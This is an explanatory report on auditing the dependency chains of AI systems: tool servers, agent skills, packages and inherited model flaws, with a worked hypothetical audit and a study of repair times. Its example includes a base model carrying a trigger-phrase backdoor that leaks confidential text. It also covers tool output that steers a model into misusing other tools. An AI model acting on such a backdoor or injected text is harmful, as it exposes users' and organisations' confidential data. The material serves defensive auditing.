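An attacker can often easily influence the input to a tool server. In 81% of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues studied, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. One tool that converted web pages to plain text did not check which addresses it fetched, so it could expose pages meant only for the server's own network. The model writes the address, and text from an outsider may have influenced the model. The developers added a check, but a user later reported ways around it.

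### Exposure at depth through tool servers and skills

None of these studies measures how deep flawed packages lie in the dependency trees of tool servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* counts the libraries that servers import most often and warns that a bug in a popular one could spread widely, but gives no breakdown by depth. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers far more tools, with 1,328,233 descriptions from 17 marketplaces, but is about what the tools do.

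The closest measurement is of agent skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with scripts. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills collected in June 2026. A skill can use other skills, packages and outside services, including tool servers. About 37% of skills have at least one such dependency, but only 1.4% have a field for declaring it. The researchers therefore wrote a program to extract dependencies from the instructions and scripts. On 500 skills labelled by hand, it found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were real.

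When each skill is treated as the system being audited, 72% of the links from skills to npm packages and 73% of the links to PyPI packages are at depth two or more, because the package comes in through another skill. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 names three other skills and no packages, but brings in 1,754 packages through them.

Those percentages cover all packages, whether flawed or not. Jia and colleagues also searched for particular packages and services with a history of attacks or vulnerabilities:

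| Component | Skills that reach it | Only at depth two or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, an npm package | 3,413 | 3,345 | 98% |
| Nx, an npm package | 81 | 53 | 65% |
| MCP services with reported flaws or malicious code | 29 | 27 | 93% |

The package counts show potential exposure. Attackers had compromised certain releases of axios, and a skill that depends on axios without specifying a version gets whichever release is available at the time. The 93% figure for MCP services is based on only 29 skills, some of which come from the same repository and inherit the same service, so it could easily be different in another sample.

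The study's figures for malicious skills do not belong in this table. The study reports that 26 of 194 skills reach a known malicious skill only through a dependency, but that count seems to include direct dependencies (depth one). The other 168 are apparently labeled malicious themselves.

Jia and colleagues did not trace the services' own dependencies, so if a skill uses a tool server that contains a flawed package, their graph would stop at the server. An auditor can fill this gap for local servers by using the servers' package inventories. Some skills depend on each other in a loop, but this does not disrupt the backward search. Matching skills by name alone would confuse some skills with others, since 59% share their name with at least one other.

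### Remote servers that an auditor cannot inspect

When somebody reports a flaw in a library, an auditor can't tell from outside whether a remote tool server uses that library, so the answer stays "unknown" until the operator replies. A test that finds nothing is weak evidence here too, and tests that go beyond normal use need the operator's permission.

A remote server can also change after the audit. Among the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51% had changed their description, packages or address between versions. About 41% had made what the paper calls a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. About 90% of the servers with silent changes had rewritten their description at some point, and many rewrites are probably harmless. More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2% of the 8,900, moved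 to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry does not store tool definitions at all, so it has no record of changes to them. MCP does let a server notify applications that its tool list has changed, but this works only if the server sends the notice. The auditor therefore has to keep separate records:

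| Record | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The server's address | A move to another host | New software on the same host |
| A hash of the full tool list | Any change to names, descriptions or inputs | New code behind the same descriptions |
| A log of calls and results | What data the server received and what text it returned | What the server did with the data |
| A bill of materials from the operator | The packages at the time of writing | Later changes, or anything the operator left out |

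The application should check the address and the hash every time it connects, and ask for approval again if either has changed. An annual check would be far too slow, since half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published. It is best to take the hash from the list the application itself receives, because a server can send different lists to different users.

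Some servers disappear before an auditor can re-examine them. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later. The number of confirmed servers had more than tripled over the previous three days, so differences between the scans may explain some of the loss. The auditor should still save the tool list and logs as soon as a warning appears.

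Even without a package list, an auditor can work out the most harm a remote server could do. The server could disclose any data or passwords that the application sends it, and it could return any text to the model. That text could lead the model to misuse any other tool in the same context. An organisation can limit both risks by giving the server a password that works for only one task and keeping it out of any context that contains tools for sending messages or changing records.

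If the server's code is public, the organisation can instead run its own copy at a fixed version. It can then list the packages the server uses and control when they change. But a local copy may be able to read the user's files, so it should run in a container with access only to what it needs.

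## One audit worked through with numbers

System S is a hypothetical assistant that answers customers' emails. Four of its components have flaws: two contain vulnerable functions, one is a malicious release, and one is a base model with a harmful behaviour. All the figures for S are assumptions except the 68.5% chance that a model's parent is on record, which comes from the study by Chen and colleagues.

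### The inventory and the depth of each flaw

S runs a language model, M2, using an inference library, L. L uses a parser, P, to read its settings. S also has a tool server, T, that opens web pages customers link to. T fetches the pages with a web library, H, which also uses P to read them. T runs in the same container image as S, so L and H share one installed copy of P. A developer made M2 by merging two models, M1 and N, both fine-tuned from the base model M0.

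The four flaws are:

- **T:** a function that S calls will fetch any address, including pages meant only for the organisation's own network.
- **P:** one function can leak the program's memory when it reads a malformed web page.
- **H:** the installed release is malicious and copies passwords and keys during installation.
- **M0:** when a message contains a certain phrase, the model adds any confidential text it can see to its reply.

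With only one system to audit, it is simplest to search forwards from S:

| Depth | Components reached | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, M2, T | T |
| 2 | P, H, M1, N | P, H |
| 3 | M0 | M0 |

Three of the four flaws lie at depth two or more, so the pair share is 75%. An audit of only direct dependencies would find the flaw in T and correctly report that S is exposed, but it would miss the other three flaws.

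An audit that stopped at depth two would find three flaws but could misjudge one of them, because it would reach P through L but would not follow the arrow from H to P, which is the third step on the other route.

### Which of the three code flaws can do harm

The flaw in T can do harm because S calls the vulnerable function with addresses that the model writes, and a customer's email can influence what the model writes.

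The answer for P depends on the route. L calls only the function that reads settings, which is safe. H calls the vulnerable function on every page that T opens. The shortest route from S to P runs through L, so an auditor who checked only that route would find no call to the vulnerable function and wrongly clear P.

Checking every route separately can take a long time in a large dependency tree. It is easier to start at the vulnerable function and find its callers, then their callers, and so on back to S. Here the auditor would first check the two components that use P directly and find the call from H straight away.

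H needs no call-path check because its malicious code ran when somebody built the image. S is therefore affected even if T has never opened a page.

### Whether the base model's behaviour survived

Suppose the behaviour survives fine-tuning with probability 0.8 in M1 and 0.6 in N, and each route has a survival rate of 0.5 at the merge:

| Route | Fine-tuning | Merge | Chance of reaching M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
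| Through M1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Through N | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

If the routes are independent, the behaviour reaches M2 with probability 1 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.58. But both routes end in the same merge, so independence is doubtful. Splitting the calculation by which parents still have the behaviour makes the assumption easier to see:

| Parents with the behaviour | Chance | Chance that it survives the merge | Product |
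|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Only M1 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Only N | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The total is again 0.58. If a clean parent usually suppresses the behaviour, the survival rates at the merge might be 0.5 with two flawed parents and 0.1 with one, for a total of 0.28. If merging rarely removes it, rates of 0.95 and 0.7 would give 0.76. The auditor can't tell from such a wide range whether S is affected, and so has to test M2.

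The auditor also has to discover that M2 descends from M0. If each of the four lineage links is recorded with probability 0.685, independently of the others, the chance that a given route is fully recorded is 0.685² = 47%. The chance that at least one route is fully recorded is 1 − 0.53² = 72%.

However, Chen and colleagues counted models with a correct declaration, not individual links. M2's publisher may well have named both parents or neither. In that case, the chance of seeing at least one route falls to 0.685 × (1 − 0.315²) = 62%. Of 100 systems like S, about 58 would have the behaviour, and an auditor following declared parents would reach M0 in only 36 to 42 of those 58.

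Suppose that M2's publisher named both parents and M1's publisher named M0, but N's publisher named no parent. The auditor would see only one route and estimate the chance of survival at 0.40 instead of 0.58. The auditor could recover the missing link by comparing N's answers with M0's, and should record it as inferred.

### Ranking the findings

A simple way to rank the findings is to multiply the likelihood of harm over the next three months by its seriousness, scored from 0 to 100. For M0, the likelihood is the 0.58 chance that the behaviour survived times an assumed 0.2 chance that somebody triggers it. For H, the likelihood is the chance that the attacker already has working passwords.

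| Finding | Likelihood (assumed) | Harm (assumed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.90 | 100 | 90 |
| T | 0.30 | 60 | 18 |
| P | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| M0 | 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116 | 70 | 8.1 |

The scores add up to about 126. T, the only finding from a direct-only audit, accounts for 14% of that.

One repair can deal with several findings, so the auditor should also compare repairs:

| Repair | Routes to a flaw that it cuts | Of those, routes that can do harm | Score removed |
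|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off T | 3 | 3 | 118 |
| Install a clean release of H | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Update T | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Update P | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Replace M2 with an unrelated model | 2 | 2 | 8.1 |

Switching off T removes the flaws in T and H, along with the only route that calls the vulnerable function in P. A team that had found only the flaw in T might update T instead and leave the malicious release in place. The number of routes alone is a poor guide to which fix should come first, since it would put replacing M2 ahead of replacing H.

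The score for H also overstates what either repair achieves. If the attacker has already copied the passwords and keys, removing H will not stop the attacker from using them, so the team has to replace them as well.

### What published priority scores add

Many security teams rank flaws with published scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites a comparison of about 132,000 vulnerabilities that found no clear correlation between the two scores.

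Other scores disagree as well. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS, EPSS and two other systems after sorting their scores into bands. No pair scored above 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Banding may exaggerate the disagreement, because two systems could rank flaws in a similar order while one gives mostly high scores and the other mostly low ones.

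Severity scores also produce many ties. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ranked vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025 and selected the top 5% by EPSS and by CVSS. The EPSS list included 16 of the 40 vulnerabilities they were looking for, and the CVSS list included five. Of the 1,919 vulnerabilities on the CVSS list, 1,678 were tied at 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of the list. In the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included four of 11 and the EPSS list included three, but a different tie-breaking rule could have reversed that result.

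For S, these scores would probably help only with T and P. EPSS covers vulnerabilities in the public CVE list, which may not include a malicious release like H or a behaviour like M0's. NVIDIA, for example, argues that a model that leaks information about its training data is behaving as expected, and that the remedy belongs in the surrounding system. Even for T and P, the published scores don't reflect whether S runs the vulnerable code. An auditor could start with the EPSS score as the likelihood and adjust it for the system.

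### Does the order hold?

Changing one assumption at a time shows which parts of the ranking are reliable:

| Change | H | T | P | M0 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 18 | 10 | 8.1 | H, T, P, M0 |
| Merging usually suppresses the behaviour (0.28) | 90 | 18 | 10 | 4.0 | H, T, P, M0 |
| Merging rarely removes the behaviour (0.76) | 90 | 18 | 10 | 10.7 | H, T, M0, P |
| Somebody triggers the behaviour with probability 0.5 | 90 | 18 | 10 | 20.3 | H, M0, T, P |
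| T opens only approved sites, which cuts the likelihoods for T and P to a fifth | 90 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.1 | H, M0, T, P |
| The image holds almost no useful passwords, so H's harm is 15 | 13.5 | 18 | 10 | 8.1 | T, H, P, M0 |

H stays first unless its harm falls below 20 or its likelihood below 0.18. Even if its likelihood were halved and T's doubled, H would still lead by 45 to 36. The team can therefore act on H before refining the estimates.

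The order of the other three is much less certain. M0 ranks above P if the chance that somebody triggers the behaviour exceeds about 25%, and above T if it exceeds about 44%. The fifth row changes two scores because an attacker has to go through T to reach the vulnerable function in P. Treating those likelihoods as unrelated would hide this dependence.

Testing M2 would replace the survival estimate with evidence. If the behaviour worked every time, M0's score would rise to 0.2 × 70 = 14, which is above P but still below T. If the test found nothing, M0 would stay last. The team can therefore repair T without waiting for the test, but should have the result before deciding between P and M0.

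### Recording the findings in VEX

The auditor can put the findings into VEX, the machine-readable format for declaring whether a flaw affects a product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows third parties as well as suppliers to write these statements. Each statement gives one status for one flaw, and "affected" must come with a recommended action. For S, the entries could be:

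| Flaw | Mark in the audit | VEX status | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Affected | Affected | Remove the release and replace passwords and keys |
| T | Affected | Affected | Update T or switch it off |
| P | Affected through H, only exposed through L | Affected | Update P, and name the route that calls the vulnerable function |
| M0 | Unknown | Under investigation | Note the inferred link and the planned test |

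VEX has no status for "exposed". If P were reachable only through L, the auditor would write "not affected" and explain that the vulnerable code never executes. With two routes, S gets only one status for P, so the auditor has to put the details of each route in the notes.

VEX can still cover the flaws that lack CVE numbers, because CISA lets authors create their own identifiers. VEX has no default status, so a missing statement about M0 doesn't mean that S is safe from it. VEX also doesn't require a severity rating, so the ranking needs a separate document.

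If the test of M2 finds nothing, it would be better for the auditor to leave the status as "under investigation" and put the test result in the notes. CISA would also allow "not affected", with a written explanation in place of one of its standard reasons, but that status means no action is necessary.

Automatic tools can make a definite statement based on an incomplete check. Govulncheck, the vulnerability checker for the programming language Go, can write VEX files with the reason "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path" when it finds no call to the flawed code. These files list "Unknown Author" by default, although CISA requires a named person or organisation to be responsible for the document. DefectDojo, a program for managing security findings, marks findings with that reason as false positives. If a similar tool examined only S and L, its wrong answer about P could pass from one program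 to the next without anyone reviewing it.

Most alerts about dependencies are false alarms, which is why teams want to automate this step. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 real cases from open-source projects, which security experts labelled at roughly 30 minutes each. The project was affected in only 22 of the cases (29.3%), and in another 38 the vulnerable code was not reachable. The best AI agent, running GPT-5.5, gave the right status 89.3% of the time, compared with 71% for answering "not affected" every time. But the agent missed about six of the 22 affected cases in an average run. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about three but raised more false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a person should still review any "not affected" verdict on a serious flaw. The benchmark used only source code and configuration files, so it could not test whether agents account for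 how an organisation has deployed the software.

Two proposals would add more detail to VEX. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) divides "affected" into "mitigated" and "requires review", which would let an auditor show that a team had already restricted T. AIVEX, a proposed extension, has fields for where a model came from and the stage of its life at which a flaw matters. Its designer told SecurityWeek (*Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model Built to Reduce Supply Chain Threat*) that the group behind the CycloneDX format was considering it. CycloneDX's status labels already differ from those in CISA's guidance, as the OpenVEX project points out, so anyone combining files from several suppliers may need to translate the labels first.

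### What the audit report should state

The audit report should tell readers what the auditor examined and what remains uncertain. For S, it could contain:

| Entry | What the report says about S |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Eight components and ten links, from the deployed image, its configuration and the model cards. Build servers and laptops not checked. |
| Depth searched | Every known route to its end. The deepest component, M0, is at depth three and declares no parent. |
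| Source of each link | Six links from installed packages and configuration, three declared by model publishers and one inferred by comparing N with M0. |
| Assumptions | Survival rates, likelihoods and harm scores, with the range tried for each. |
| Findings | H, T and P: affected. M0: exposed through M2, but unknown whether affected. |
| Ranking | H first under nearly all assumptions. The order of T, P and M0 is uncertain. |

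The coverage entry should also explain how the auditor looked for missing components. In its 2026 guidance on bills of materials, CISA asks for every transitive dependency but provides no test for whether any are missing, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out. Here, the unchecked build servers matter because H's malicious code ran during installation and may have stolen passwords there too.

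The report should give a reason for each "unknown". M0 is marked unknown because nobody has tested M2, which the team can fix by testing it. If T had been a remote server whose operator refused to list its packages, the auditor might never have learned about H or the second route to P. In that case, the report should mark T's dependencies as unknown.

The report should also name the scanner, its version, the vulnerability databases it used and the date. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven tools on the same 48 container images, and the number of findings per tool ranged from 191 to 18,680. The two most similar tools shared 69% of their combined findings, and all seven tools had no finding in common. Tools that used similar databases tended to give similar results, so a second scanner is most useful if it draws on different databases.

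## Getting a fix to the systems that need it

Developers can rarely repair a flaw at depth two or more by themselves. They have to wait for the flawed component's maintainers to release a fix, and sometimes for the maintainers of every component in between to adopt it. The wait can be longer for models, because correcting a base model doesn't fix most of the models that developers have already made from it.

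### How a fix moves through packages

Search, from the first worked example, uses an agent framework, which uses an HTTP library, which uses a parser. Suppose version 2.0 of the parser has a flaw and version 2.1 fixes it. The fix reaches Search in four steps:

1. The parser's maintainers release version 2.1.
2. The HTTP library accepts version 2.1. If its requirements already allow that version, its maintainers do nothing. Otherwise they publish a new release.
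3. The framework accepts a release of the HTTP library that allows version 2.1.
4. Search's developers rebuild the system and deploy it.

Who has to act depends on how strictly each package specifies its dependencies:

| Parser versions that the HTTP library accepts | HTTP library versions that the framework accepts | Who must act after the parser's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2.x | Any 5.x | Search |
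| Any 2.x | Exactly 5.0 | Search |
| Exactly 2.0 | Any 5.x | HTTP library, then Search |
| Exactly 2.0 | Exactly 5.0 | HTTP library, then framework, then Search |
| Exactly 2.0, but Search forces 2.1 | Either | Search |

In the second row, the framework's exact requirement causes no delay because the HTTP library needs no new release. The wait starts at the flawed package and ends at the first package up the chain that already accepts the version it needs.

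A version range helps only if it includes the fixed version. If the parser's maintainers publish the fix only as version 3.0, a package that accepts "any 2.x" will not receive it. Robinson and colleagues write that maintainers of npm packages often include security fixes in major updates that may break other programs, but give no figure. Even if every range allows the new version, a lock file keeps the old one in place until somebody regenerates the file.

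The last row of the table is a forced override, in which Search's developers set the parser's version themselves. npm has an `overrides` field for this. Python's pip normally refuses conflicting requirements, so a team has to install the fixed version in a separate step or use an installer that supports overrides. With an override, the team doesn't have to wait for other maintainers, but those maintainers may never have tested the resulting combination of versions. And if Search still forces version 2.1 a year from now, it will miss the fix for the parser's next flaw.

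When several dependency routes lead to the flawed component, the fix has to reach all of them. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, so one dependency that requires the exact old version can keep it in place. npm can install several copies of a package, so an update may replace the flawed copy on one route and leave another flawed copy on a different route.

Exact requirements delay fixes, but they also keep out malicious releases like those of LiteLLM. Liu and colleagues found that exact requirements specified a flawed version less often than ranges allowed one, but this comparison makes exact requirements look better than they are, because a range that allows a flawed version may also allow the fixed one. A rebuild is then enough to get the fix, whereas an exact requirement for a flawed version stays in force until somebody edits it.

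### Whether depth lengthens exposure

In Maven, each extra level of dependency between a package and a flaw adds about six months to the average repair time. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, estimated this by following 2,676 vulnerabilities through 132,235 projects, using data from 2005 to 2024. For each vulnerability, they found the release that followed each package's newest affected version, then did the same for the package's dependents, level by level. They used survival analysis, which estimates the share of cases still unrepaired after a given time.

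Level 0 is the flawed package itself, level 1 its direct dependents, and so on, so a package at level three has the flaw at depth three. All times are in days:

| Level | Mean time to repair | Median time to repair | Median time from last flawed release to next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 | 62 |
| 1 | 429 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 597 | 334 | 40 |
| 3 | 792 | 355 | 41 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 676 | 39 |
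| 10 | 2,075 | 1,822 | 41 |

In straight-line fits to these figures, the mean repair time rises by 190 days per level and the median by 183. The line for the means fits very well (R² = 0.99), but it was fitted to eleven averages, not to individual projects. At level three, the standard deviation is 1,055 days, larger than the mean. Depth therefore predicts the average repair time well, but it is a poor guide to how long any one repair will take.

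The paper is inconsistent about the starting point for repair time. One passage counts from when a vulnerability "is introduced" and another from when somebody publishes it. Publication seems more likely, since a median of 65 days is far too short to include the years that a flaw usually spends undiscovered. The paper also excludes cases with negative repair times, and its filtering as a whole cut the number of projects by 37%. If repair time does start at publication, some of the excluded projects had already repaired the flaw by then, and leaving them out makes repairs look slower than they are.

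Przymus and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from the number of levels rather than slow work at any one level, because the times in the last column barely change with depth. But those times start from a package's last flawed release. A package that publishes every month and keeps a flawed dependency for two years would have a time of one month in that column. The mean step times for all eleven levels add up to 915 days, less than half of the 2,075 days that repairs at level ten take. Much of the delay may therefore come from maintainers who publish new releases without updating the flawed dependency.

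### What other studies count as time to fix

Other published repair times use different clocks, and most of them stop before the fix reaches any dependent:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues, npm | First affected release | The flawed package has a fix | Median 59 months |
| Robinson and colleagues, npm | Publication of the flaw | The flawed package has a fix | Median 19 days before publication |
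| Ul Haq and colleagues, Maven | First affected release | First later release without the flaw | Average about 1,700 days |
| Przymus and colleagues, Maven | Probably publication | A package at the given level has a release without the flaw | Median 65 days at level 0, 355 at level 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, language-model projects | Release of a safe version | The project merges the update | Median 11 days |

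For most of the 59 months that Robinson and colleagues report, the public did not know about the flaw. Flaws became public a median of 71 months after the first affected release. About 83% had a fix before publication, 10% got one afterwards and 7% had none. An auditor who reads a new npm warning can therefore usually find a fixed version straight away, and any further delay comes from the packages between the flawed one and the system, and from the system's own developers.

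For Maven, Ul Haq and colleagues report that fixes took about 1,700 days on average, but also that most came within about 150 days. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if half of the fixes took 150 days or less, the other half would have to average around nine years. Perhaps 150 days is just the most common range. Either way, the average includes the time before the flaw was discovered, so it doesn't show how quickly maintainers respond to a warning.

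Liu and colleagues studied how the developers of 52 language-model projects handled flaws in their dependencies. Only nine projects (17.3%) had merged any change related to a vulnerability. Of the 100 such changes, 79 upgraded a dependency. Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the safe version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median covers only upgrades that developers made, so it excludes the 43 projects that merged no vulnerability-related changes.

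The work is usually small. About 80% of the changes consisted of one addition and one deletion, presumably to update a version number. Among the nine projects, the more popular ones had made far more of these changes. Many of the others may be code that accompanied a finished model and that nobody intended to maintain. An organisation that builds on such a project should plan to make the upgrades itself.

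### Repairing a base model and its descendants

When the HTTP library's maintainers publish a repaired release, every program that accepts the new version gets the fix. A fine-tuned model has its own copy of the altered weights, so repairing the base model does not repair it. Someone has to remake each derived model from the repaired base or fix it separately. Llama-3.1-8B had 13,724 recorded descendants in 2025, and if its weights were corrected, the developers of almost all of those models would have to make the fix themselves.

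The work depends on how the developer made the derived model:

| How the developer made the model | What to do once the base model is corrected | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Load the adapter with the corrected base, and retrain it if it performs badly | The adapter and the corrected base |
| Quantisation | Quantise the corrected model | The settings |
| Merging | Merge again from corrected parents | Every parent and the merging recipe |
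| Full fine-tuning | Train again from the corrected base | The training data, code, settings and computing power |

Adapters are the closest to ordinary packages. If the base model's publisher replaces the file and the system loads the latest revision, the system gets the correction automatically. The change may also go unnoticed and alter how the adapter behaves, which is a good reason to pin the revision and test each new one before switching to it.

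Full fine-tuning is the hardest to repeat, and outsiders usually can't do it. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of popular models by hand, and only 11 of the 41 marked as fine-tuned named a dataset. In the worked audit, a correction to M0 would reach system S only after the developers of M1 and N had both trained again and M2's developer had repeated the merge. S's team couldn't do any of this without those developers' data and recipes, though it could fine-tune M2 further and test the result.

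Derived models also change less often than the models they come from. Chen and colleagues found that 8% of all models changed over 17 weeks. Their totals imply that about 28% of base models changed, compared with 7% of derived ones. They identified changes by looking for words such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix" in the titles of file uploads, so the figures cover revisions of any kind, few of which may be safety repairs.

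Users are unlikely to hear about a correction, because only 0.1% of all models, and at most 1.3% of those that changed, had an entry in the field that names a newer version. Auditors can't rely on this field and should regularly compare file hashes with the base model's repository.

Publishers sometimes delete a model instead of correcting it. At 127 base models a week, a year's deletions would equal about 13% of all the base models on the site. Deleting a flawed model protects new users, but models derived from it keep any flaw they inherited. Their developers also lose the original they would need for a comparison test, and a separate adapter stops working unless its users have kept a copy of the base. A publisher who finds a serious flaw would help more by leaving the model card online with a warning, a hash of the flawed file and a link to the replacement.

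Chen and colleagues recommend that publishers sign and number each version of a model and publish how they trained it, so that users can return to an earlier version or repeat the training. They also suggest that Hugging Face offer fixed snapshots of a model's whole dependency graph. The two industry developers they interviewed thought that thorough testing cost too much for most model users. Many organisations may therefore adopt a corrected model without checking it.

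### When no fix exists

Sometimes no fix is available. For example, vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair its older engine. Going back to an earlier version seldom helps, because in the flawed packages that Liu and colleagues examined, a median of 87.5% of versions had at least one known flaw. The remaining options differ in cost and remaining risk. The cost estimates here are rough.

| Option | Cost | Remaining risk | How to check |
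|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the component | Hours for a close substitute, weeks if much of the code or many prompts rely on the old one | The substitute may have flaws of its own, or share the same dependency, base model or copied code | Search the new dependency graph for the flawed component |
| Convert a model file to safetensors | Minutes for each model, on an isolated machine | Behaviour in the weights stays, and a program may still load the old file | Delete the old file, record the new hash and compare the model's answers before and after |
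| Retrain the model | Data, computing time and a full evaluation | The behaviour may survive, and other risks may grow | Repeat the original test and the general safety tests |
| Block the call | A small code or configuration change, and the loss of a feature | Another route may reach the same function, and a later change may restore the call | Send a harmless test input by every known route |
| Restrict a tool | A change of permissions, and staff time for approvals | The model can still misuse whatever the tool is allowed to do | Attempt a forbidden action and confirm that the server refuses it |
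| Withdraw the system | The whole service, until a replacement is ready | Stolen passwords still work, and forgotten copies may still run | Confirm that no copy responds and that the old passwords fail |

Converting a file requires opening it, so the machine that does the conversion should have no network access and hold no passwords.

Blocking the call protects against a vulnerable function but not against a malicious release that has already run. Retraining can address behaviour in the weights, but its results vary widely, as Zhan and colleagues found in experiments with coding models. Restricting the model's tools is usually quicker and more certain, because it can remove the model's ability to send files to an attacker, whatever its weights contain. A team can restrict the tools on the first day and then decide whether to retrain or replace the model.

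### Checking the repair

Before applying a repair, the team should confirm that its test attack works on the old system, then repeat it on the repaired system with the same settings. Repairs are often incomplete. SGLang's first fixes left the repair incomplete, and a user found ways around the address check that one tool server's developers had added.

For a package, the auditor should check the version installed on the running system, because an updated requirements file doesn't affect that system until somebody rebuilds the image and restarts the program. The check should cover every installed copy, including those bundled inside other packages. It also helps to add an automatic test that stops the build if the flawed version returns.

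If the fixed component is a model, the team should repeat the test for the inherited behaviour and the model's other safety tests, because retraining can remove one flaw but make the model more vulnerable to other problems, such as prompt injection.

### Repair times and the speed of attack

Long repair times have become more dangerous because attackers can now find old flaws much faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers are using programs built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search a target exhaustively and at little cost. The agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The programs are easy to detect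 for now because they are noisy.

A median repair time of 355 days at depth three gives attackers plenty of time to exploit a flaw. The NCSC says attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years, though these examples don't show how soon attackers exploit a newly announced flaw in a library.

AI also helps defenders to find and fix flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But each fix is another update for dependent projects to adopt, and faster discovery does not speed up adoption. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports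 that the NCSC had already warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. A team can install a fix that quickly only if it doesn't have to wait for anyone else. Even if every Maven package included the fix in its next release, the typical gap between releases would add about 40 days for each package that had to be updated. For a serious flaw at depth two or more, the team should therefore force the fixed version or block the call to the flawed code on the first day, and remove that measure once the packages in between include the fix.

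Installing every new release within hours would increase the risk of installing a malicious one. PyPI took about two and a half hours to remove the malicious versions of LiteLLM, and a team that updated automatically during that time could have installed one. It is safer to update that quickly only when a security advisory names the release as a fix, and to wait a few days before installing routine updates.
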